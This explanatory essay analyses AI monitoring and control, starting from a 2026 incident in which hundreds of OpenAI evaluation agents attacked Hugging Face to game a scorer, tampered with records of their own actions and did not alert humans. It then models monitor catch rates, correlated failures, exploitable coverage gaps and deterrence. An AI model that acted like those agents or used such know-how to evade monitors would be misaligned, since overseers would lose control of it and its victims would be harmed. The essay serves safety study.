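AI agents helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attacking agents' own logs on a sandbox they had used. Much of the evidence therefore survived because those agents didn't delete it, as a more careful intruder might have.

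OpenAI also gave outside investigators access to the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

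The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, working from records of the agents' actions, believed that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said much the same in its first public statement on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the scorer worked and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60.

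Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They kept going because they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company largely to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. A log of commands alone would probably never have revealed that this was their main motive. Knowing the motive matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed it.

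The investigators tested how complete their account was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely author. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board, whereas an earlier selection of about 285 transcripts from OpenAI had covered only about 30%.

The investigation had other weaknesses that are harder to fix. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked 20 of the estimates against OpenAI's records. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, and they didn't notice it lying but can't rule that out. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could redact non-public information from their report.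 Their remit didn't include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that towards the end some agents had begun to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, while the investigators had no comparable protection for these records. It suggests that the share of altered transcripts may be much higher than 7%, whereas Wijk and colleagues expect it to be only somewhat higher. More crude tests would hardly change the account of the incident. Skilful tampering is the bigger worry, since it would have been the hardest for the investigators to find.

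OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether they do, and anyone relying on its monitors would need to know.

### Barriers without a tripwire

Containment failed both before and after the rebuild, and the shared service was involved each time. OpenAI's barriers for keeping the agents off the internet and away from each other both depended on that service. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

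Some barriers held. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. After credentials were cancelled at Hugging Face, the remaining agents kept trying keys that no longer worked.

Something other than Hugging Face's defences weakened the attack before it ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the investigators identified as the attack's leading coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was or why it did so. If the agents had kept running, the damage might have been considerably worse.

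Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Isolation still has some value, because each closed route leaves an agent fewer options and gives people more time to notice what it is doing.

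The alert of 27 June triggered no set response and left the decision to the staff on duty, so it was not a tripwire. OpenAI has since introduced something closer to one. Its monitors of agents' reasoning now page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts, and teams are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

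A rule like that could have made a large difference on 27 June. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run two weeks before the break-in. But when OpenAI interrupted its evaluations after the crash in July, it made repairs and restarted, and the agents were back online within hours. A tripwire gives people time to investigate, and how much risk it removes depends on what they find out before they restart the system.

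### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI's products include auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them and can block them or ask the user for confirmation. After the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the runs five and a half hours after the alert, so a day's notice should have been enough if somebody had acted on it.

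These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a successful test on an incident OpenAI hadn't yet studied. OpenAI describes the auto-review experiments as preliminary, and its report gives neither the number of transcripts tested nor the rate of false alarms. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve the monitoring methods in its investigation. If the current monitor benefited from that work, its success on this case was partly due to hindsight.

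A monitor that wrongly flags only one run in a thousand would produce 50 false alarms in 50,000 runs, and staff who had just cleared 50 harmless cases might not check the next one carefully. Auto-review partly avoids this problem because it can block an action without waiting for staff, but each false alarm then interrupts legitimate work.

The reviewing model also has to be willing to object. In the transcripts from the incident, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did. One agent refused to join the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. Auto-review may well do better, since the reviewing model's whole job is to review others rather than finish its own task, but the incident is a reason not to expect agents to report each other unprompted.

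### Lightly guarded and easy to catch

Monitoring can probably do more than it did in July, because OpenAI ran the evaluation without several of its usual safeguards. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and the agents had neither auto-review nor the instructions that tell its coding products to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard product set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Most of that reduction came from the agents behaving better, so it doesn't measure how often monitoring catches attacks.

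OpenAI removed some of these protections because a classifier that blocks hacking would spoil a test of how well a model can hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, which wouldn't affect the test score unless somebody intervened. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding work and much less in research runs like these. It has since extended that monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models.

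The retrospective tests probably overstate how well the same monitors would do against a system that was hiding from people. These agents planned the attack openly in their chains of thought. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about deceiving humans. Most of their attempts to disguise what they had done were aimed at the imaginary scorer, which they apparently assumed wouldn't read their chains of thought.

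Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. A later system could plan something similar without writing the plan down, and the attack could involve far fewer agents. If a monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each participant, and its misses were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only a 1% chance of flagging an agent working alone.

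## How much a fallible monitor lowers the chance of catastrophe

If an AI system working alone keeps trying to cause harm, it can give its overseers as many chances to notice as hundreds of agents would, but each attempt is also another chance to succeed. The value of a monitor against such a system depends on whether it is likely to catch the system before an attempt succeeds.

Suppose each attempt can end in one of three ways. The monitor catches it, with probability c. It succeeds, with probability s. Or it fails without anyone noticing, and the system tries again. A catch ends the matter for good. If V is the chance that the system eventually succeeds, then

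V = s + (1 − s − c)V

because the system either succeeds immediately or fails unnoticed and is back where it started. Solving for V gives

V = s / (s + c)

With s at 1%, the results look like this:

| Chance of catching each attempt (c) | Chance that the system eventually succeeds (V) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 1.2% |

Here, a monitor that catches only 2% of attempts still prevents two catastrophes out of three, because the outcome depends on the ratio of c, the chance of catching an attempt, to s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Containment that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore helps as much as a monitor that catches ten times as many attempts. With s at 0.1% and c at 2%, the system succeeds 4.8% of the time, the same as with s at 1% and c at 20%.

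These figures apply to a system that is trying to cause harm. If the system has only a 5% chance of starting to try in a given year, catching 20% of attempts lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.24%. That is a large reduction for a mediocre monitor, but 0.24% is still 12 times the British regulator's suggested limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people.

Assuming that every catch stops the system is generous, because an alert has no effect unless somebody acts on it. If half of all catches lead to a response and the system carries on after the rest, the effective c drops from 20% to 10%, and the 4.8% rises to 9.1%. If only one catch in ten leads to a response, it rises to 33%. OpenAI's staff let the agents continue on 27 June, so what happened that day does not count as a catch by this standard. The response also has to reach every copy of the system, which took OpenAI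 ten days in July.

### Systems that choose their moment

The formula also gives the system unlimited attempts, which makes monitoring look better than it may be. If the system makes at most n attempts, its chance of success is

s / (s + c) × (1 − (1 − s − c)ⁿ)

If an AI makes ten attempts and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of catastrophe is 9.6% without a monitor and 4.3% with one that catches 20% of attempts. With a single attempt, the chance is 1% either way, because a monitor that only reports what has already happened can't stop the first attempt from succeeding.

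A monitor that checks actions before they take effect can lower the chance of catastrophe because it makes a harmful attempt less likely to succeed. This matters most for a system that waits for a good opportunity. If the system waits until its chance of success is 30%, a monitor that reports afterwards leaves the risk at 30%, while one that blocks 80% of harmful actions lowers it to 6%.

Some methods come with formal guarantees, but these may concern averages. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which several overseers weaker than the agent penalise its risky actions. The method keeps adjusting their caution to hold the long-run rate of violations near a chosen level. With the level set at 10%, the researchers measured violation rates of 9.7% on software tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. But a system that does one terrible thing after a year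 of good behaviour still has a very low violation rate, and the researchers say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

A capable system could also look for places the monitor doesn't cover. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of activity and catches 80% of the attempts it sees. It would catch 76% of all attempts by a system that acts at random, but none by a system that knows which 5% is uncovered and acts only there. Extending coverage to 99% would raise the share of random attempts caught to 79%, but the monitor would still catch nothing if the system knew the remaining gap. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the system kept trying until it succeeded or was caught, it would eventually succeed 1.3% of the time at 95% coverage if it acted at random, and always if it knew the gap.

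Most real systems would fall somewhere between the two, with partial knowledge of what their overseers check. A developer that can't check everything should therefore choose what to skip at random, and choose again each time. The system then can't exploit the gap even if it knows how large the gap is. Randomness doesn't help with gaps the developer doesn't know about. In 2026, outside evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that could have left hundreds of agent actions unwatched, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps affecting its production safeguards.

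### Damage that no single alert reveals

The analysis so far assumes that each attempt is a distinct event that a monitor either catches or misses. A system could instead do slightly worse work across thousands of tasks, with each lapse looking like an ordinary mistake. Suppose honest work looks suspicious 5% of the time and subtly sabotaged work 6% of the time. In 100 pieces of work, a reviewer would expect five suspicious ones from an honest system and six from a sabotaging one, but chance alone easily moves either number by two. In 10,000 pieces, the expected numbers are 500 and 600, and chance typically moves them by only about 20, so the sabotage would be obvious to anyone who added up the results.

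This only works if the reviewer knows the honest rate and can still repair the damage after 10,000 tasks. However, an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, cited in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), suggests that adding up helps. The experiment tested attacks spread over a series of code changes. Including a monitor that tracked suspicious connections from one change to the next cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

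Other harms leave no trace in a single transcript. Xu's main example is an assistant that serves many customers and might leak one customer's data to another. If it gives a customer an address, the transcript looks the same whether the address belongs to that customer or to somebody else. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to rerun the request with different background data and compare the answers. The same difficulty arises with a model that deliberately underperforms or behaves differently when it thinks people are watching.

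Xu applies a standard statistical limit to such cases. For any monitor that reads one transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + D/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags and the share of harmless ones that it passes. D measures how different the two kinds of transcript are, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never look alike. When D is 0, the limit on balanced accuracy is 50%, so no monitor can do better than a coin toss, however intelligent it is.

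Actual monitors did much worse than the limit even when leaks should have been easy to detect. In Xu's easiest test, the leaked value was of an obviously wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program got every case right, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. In a related test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do better, although Xu found no sign that the more capable models in this group did.

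*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects more sweeping results, including a proof that, for sufficiently complex systems, no general procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Großmann concludes that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. These theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a perfect monitor but not one that catches one attempt in five, which was enough to remove most of the risk in the basic calculation.

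### A few real alerts among thousands

A monitor could catch every attempt by flagging everything, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month and ten of them contain a harmful attempt. Its monitor flags 80% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. That produces eight real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

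cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of tasks that are harmful and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.08%, or about one alert in 1,250.

If the staff can investigate 500 alerts a month and cannot tell which are the most serious, they will reach about 5% of the real ones. This lowers the effective catch rate from 80% to 4%. For a persistent system with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of eventual success rises from 1.2% to 20%.

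A less sensitive monitor might do better. If a stricter threshold reduced the false alarms to 100 a month and the catch rate to 40%, the staff could read every alert, and the effective catch rate would also be 40%. The company could also keep the sensitive monitor and pass its alerts to a slower, more careful one. If the second monitor kept 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about seven real alerts and 100 false ones would reach the staff. But this assumes the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The harmless tasks that fooled the first monitor are those that look most like sabotage, so they will probably be hard for the second one too.

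False-alarm rates in published experiments are often well above 1%. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other agents and could intervene when they thought a run was going wrong. They raised false alarms on 16 of 90 checks of successful runs by the strongest agent (18%) and 5 of 59 by the weaker ones (8%). A company could tolerate these rates when looking for ordinary failures, as these supervisors were, because such failures are much more common than sabotage. But when looking for sabotage, a rate of 8% would produce 80,000 alerts per million harmless tasks.

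Checking more of a reply helps a monitor catch more leaks but also raises more false alarms. When Xu's monitors compared only the data the customer had asked for, they detected 99.7% of leaks in that data and falsely flagged 0.9% of clean traffic, but they missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

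### When layers fail together

Developers can use more than one monitor. Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attempts. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a common cause that defeats all three, such as a shared login service. That cause alone lets 2% of attempts through, and the independent misses add about 0.05 percentage points. The total is about 2%, which is 20 times the rate if all misses were independent.

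A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the 2%, while halving the part due to the shared cause would cut it to about 1.1%. Finding what the layers have in common is therefore likely to be a better use of money than adding another layer.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then checked seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if the system drew dangerous lessons from its safety training.

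Dung and Mai's analysis was exploratory, done on paper, and did not include monitoring. They regard monitoring as different enough from training to be a promising extra layer. That seems right, since a monitor might catch harmful behaviour that training failed to remove. But collusion between AI systems, one of their seven conditions, is an obvious threat whenever one AI monitors another.

AI monitors can also fail together without colluding, by making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation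 of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3.

Averaging n equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation r is about as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three models with r at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with r at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Spotting sabotage isn't the same as forecasting, but a developer that uses three models as monitors should not assume that their errors are independent.

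*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) is the most direct test, and it concerns monitors that approve or reject payments. It tested twelve monitors, each pairing one of four small models with one of three records to check proposed payments against: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the vendor's website. Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraud came through one record and fooled only the monitors that read that record. Larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed the same pattern. Four different models reading the same forged invoice may therefore offer little more protection than one.

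Zanolini then compared rules for combining the verdicts. A rule that required approvals based on at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no better at stopping fraud.

But the twelve monitors failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance. One attack made so many monitors reject correct payments that the only ones still approving all read the same record. No rule could then both stop every fraud and let every correct payment through. Adding a simple program that compared the payment details with the vendor record solved the problem for the attacks Zanolini measured, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program. Payments are an easy case because they have independent records of the right answer, which the work of a coding or research agent often lacks.

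Even layers that share no software, supplier or data face the same adversary, and a very capable adversary may itself be the common cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system is poor at avoiding detection, so that each of three layers misses 5% of its attempts. There is a 10% chance that it is good at it, so that each layer misses 55%. Each layer still misses 10% on average, and for a system of known skill the misses are independent. Yet the chance that all three miss an attempt is

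0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 1.7%

This is 17 times the 0.1% that multiplying the averages would give, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the system is good at avoiding detection. Layers that don't depend on outwitting the system, such as the lack of a network connection or Zanolini's simple program, are therefore especially valuable.

### How well monitors have done so far

The calculations require measured catch rates, and METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes one attempt to obtain them. Researchers gave an agent a main task and a secret side task, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. A monitor that knew only about the main task then read the transcript and scored how suspicious it was. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

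When the agent was GPT-5, the monitors caught an average of 52% of the side tasks it completed if they saw only its actions and outputs, and 80% if they also saw its reasoning. (METR's summary gives an improvement of over 50 percentage points, which doesn't match its detailed results.) A common mistake was to notice the odd behaviour but explain it away as part of the main task.

If a system keeps trying and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, raising the catch rate from 52% to 80% hardly matters, because it lowers the chance of eventual success only from 1.9% to 1.2%. The higher catch rate makes a much larger difference if the system tries only once and the monitor can block the attempt, because the share of attempts that get past the monitor falls from 48% to 20%.

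Both catch rates probably overstate how reliable the monitors are. The experiment had only six main tasks and nine side tasks. Nobody had trained the agents to hide what they were doing, and most behaved very suspiciously. Großmann also cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it. On the other hand, METR hadn't tried hard to improve the monitors' performance either.

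In the same experiment, when the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, agents got away with more side tasks the longer their time horizon was compared with the monitor's. Time horizon, METR's measure of a model's ability, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. A developer that keeps the same monitor while its agents improve should therefore expect the catch rate to fall. It can partly compensate by giving the monitor more computing time. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that this helps a weak monitor watch a strong agent, and helps more if the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought.

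In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the gap. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

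| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A guard who guesses is right half the time, so the result for Debate is less reassuring than it looks. These estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Such a chain works only if every check succeeds. If oversight of each new generation succeeded 90% of the time and any failure were permanent, people would be more likely than not to lose control within seven generations.

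These were simple games, and role-playing an escape is far easier than escaping, so the percentages can't directly replace c in the basic formula. Some results from individual games were also more encouraging than the totals. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing flaws that worked but no better at hiding them from the guard. In Mafia, greater ability helped the guards more than it helped their opponent. How quickly oversight falls behind therefore depends partly on the task, and developers have some choice over which tasks they give an overseer.

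Companies have little practical experience with such chains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight in production. It also reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a control safety case for deploying a powerful, potentially misaligned system.

Ordinary monitors, on the other hand, are in daily use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report*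 (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool them. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read those notes. The best models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR judged that defeating the monitors would be very hard for them.

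The assessment has some weaknesses as evidence. Any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out, and all could redact non-public information. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

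Monitors can already rely less on written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors that read the chain of thought will gradually lose their advantage over those that see only actions. In METR's experiment with GPT-5, the detection rate was 80% for a monitor that read the chain of thought and 52% for one that saw only actions.

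Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some of them in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be a useful second line. Like Zanolini's monitors reading different records, they use different evidence from monitors that read the chain of thought, so they might catch a system that left something out of it.

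All this leaves a developer very unsure of its catch rate, and an average hides the danger. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its monitor catches 20% of attempts and a 10% chance that the system can evade it almost completely, so that c is 0.1%. The average catch rate is about 18%, which would give a persistent system a 5.3% chance of success if s is 1%. The correct calculation averages the outcomes instead:

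0.9 × 4.8% + 0.1 × 91% ≈ 13.4%

Doubling the catch rate in the likely case, from 20% to 40%, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 11.3%. Raising the catch rate in the unlikely case from 0.1% to 2% would lower it to 7.6%. The developer would therefore gain more from a crude monitor that still works against a very capable system than from a much better version of its current monitor.

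## Whether the risk of being caught deters an AI system

A monitor might deter an AI system from attempting harm, as well as making any attempt less likely to succeed. Speed cameras can deter drivers without photographing anybody, because drivers who know about a camera weigh the fine against the minutes they would save by speeding.

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed how far the authorities should go to prevent crime when they can change both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. The would-be offender compares the expected gain with the expected loss. For an AI system, an attempt pays only if

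s × G > c × L

Here s is the chance that the attempt succeeds and c is the chance that overseers catch it. G is what the system would gain from success and L is what it would lose if caught, both compared with carrying on as normal. If s is 1% and c is 20%, G must be more than 20 times L for the attempt to be worthwhile. The ratio is the same for a system that plans to keep trying until it succeeds or gets caught, because the odds against it eventually succeeding are still 20 to 1.

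Containment also deters an AI system from misbehaving. If it makes success ten times less likely, the gain from success has to be more than 200 times the loss from being caught, rather than 20 times, for an attempt to be worthwhile. False alarms weaken deterrence, because a system has less reason to behave well if it may be shut down anyway. If overseers mistakenly shut down 5% of harmless systems, the ratio needed without containment drops from 20 to 15.

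Deterrence could be especially useful against one-off, irreversible harm, because the risk of failing and being reported might stop the system from making a first attempt.

### Why inspectors should choose at random

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited means checks on someone who may profit from breaking the rules. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that the inspector aims to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as reliably and early as possible.

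Suppose an inspector can visit one of ten warehouses each month. If the visits follow alphabetical order, a smuggler always knows which nine are safe. If the inspector draws lots, every warehouse has a 10% chance of a visit, and the smuggler gains nothing from knowing how the lottery works. When an inspection always finds the goods, smuggling stops paying once the chance of a visit, x, is high enough that

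x > G / (G + L)

If a smuggler would lose nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, smuggling has a negative expected return once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. At a warehouse where the gain equals the loss, that chance must exceed 50%, so the lottery that decides which warehouses to inspect should pick the most tempting ones more often.

But once the smuggler gives up, the inspector is tempted to save money by not inspecting, which makes smuggling profitable again. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe how an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. An AI developer could likewise publish how much it checks while keeping the random selection secret. It would then have to keep checking at that rate even in years when it found nothing.

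### Monitoring without physical control

Nuclear safeguards are the best-established example of this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspectors, cameras and seals to check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It cannot physically stop a country from breaking its agreement (IAEA, 1983). The standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead aims for timely detection of any diversion and for "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

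Under these aims, the agency defined a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, about enough for one bomb after manufacturing losses. The time limit for detection depended on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb components, which was seven to ten days for plutonium metal and about a year for natural uranium. Inspectors checked random samples, aiming for a 90–95% chance of detection and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

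These figures describe how likely the agency was to detect a diversion, but deterrence depends on what a government believes. According to the booklet, the agency could not know how a government perceived the risk or how severely other countries would punish a violation. Detection might not deter a government much without effective sanctions.

Good safeguards can also push violations to places that inspectors don't check. In 1983 inspectors had no right to search a country for undeclared sites, and the booklet described Iraq as abiding by its obligations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that relied largely on undeclared sites and activities.

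How much diversion IAEA safeguards have deterred is hard to determine. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the agency has prevented diversion in time. But a government that secretly considered diverting plutonium and decided against it would leave no evidence. By 1983 the agency had applied safeguards for 20 years without finding a diversion. That could mean that deterrence worked, that no government was tempted, or that the inspectors missed something.

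Safeguards show that governments will invest heavily in monitoring that cannot stop a violation by itself. They are less useful as evidence about AI, because governments have territory, trade and reputations to lose, while it is less clear what an AI system has to lose.

### What an AI system has to lose

In a February 2025 essay, part of a series on AI alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI system's best option for seizing power with its best option for behaving well. The choice depends on how satisfied the system is with behaving well, how much it wants what seizing power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing.

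His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, steal and then live on the run. A good salary, a conscience or a fear of prison might be enough to stop her.

A developer can therefore deter a system by making good behaviour more worthwhile, without threatening it. Suppose a system values success at 25, carrying on as normal at 1 and being caught at 0. If the chance of success (s) is 1% and the chance of being caught (c) is 20%, the expected gain from an attempt is 0.24 and the expected loss is 0.20, so the system does better by trying. If the developer raises the value of carrying on to 2, the expected gain falls to 0.23 and the expected loss rises to 0.40, so the system does better by not trying, even though the monitor has not improved.

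In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith suggests rewards such as limited control over a secure set of computers. If nobody knows what a system wants, its developer could save its weights and promise to reward it once people understand its motives better. This would work only if the system believed the promise, and Carlsmith thinks long-term promises are harder to make credible than short-term ones.

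He is much warier of punishment. The welfare of AI systems may turn out to matter, and he fears that a world in which powerful agents threaten each other could go terribly wrong for everybody. He is more open to withholding a reward from a system that misbehaves, and he doesn't count retraining as a threat unless people do it mainly because the system dislikes it.

### When deterrence fails

A system that expects its developer to replace it soon may have almost nothing to lose. If L, its loss from being caught, is zero, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile, however good the monitor is. AI companies replace their models often, so this could be common. Saving the old weights might help deter a system that cares about its own future. A system that cares about a goal instead may still have something to lose, because getting caught could lead the developer to train that goal out of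 later models.

A system might also value success so much that no realistic monitor could deter it. Even if only 0.01% of attempts succeed and overseers catch 99% of them, a system should still try if it values success at 10,000 times the loss from being caught. Carlsmith is more hopeful about deterring systems whose motives are short-term or easy to satisfy. He also points out that fear of failure hardly matters to a system powerful enough to be almost sure of success. With a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught, an attempt is worthwhile if the gain is more than a nineteenth of the loss.

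Other systems may give little weight to consequences. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 invented workplace scenarios. In some, the model could hide a message recommending that the company stop using it. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios and collected more than 600,000 samples.

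One of these features was a hint that a person would review the model's actions, such as a note from a manager who planned to check its emails. The hint seldom had a large effect, and when it did, the models didn't consistently behave better. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything also mattered little, which the researchers interpret as some evidence that models aren't strongly driven by consequences. Explicitly telling the models not to do things people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects, and it improved their behavior more than the hint of review did.

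The study has limits as a test of deterrence. The cues about whether misbehaviour would work were often subtle, so some models may have missed them. The researchers had also adjusted the scenarios until models misbehaved, and some models remarked that they might be in a test. More capable models have since replaced the newest ones tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. However, the researchers found no clear trend of strategic considerations, as a group, mattering more in more capable models.

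An AI system that ignores consequences is unlikely to wait for a gap in the monitoring, so a monitor has a fair chance of catching it. A system that weighs consequences and knows where the gaps are is more dangerous. In those gaps, its chance of being caught is close to zero, so the risk barely deters it.

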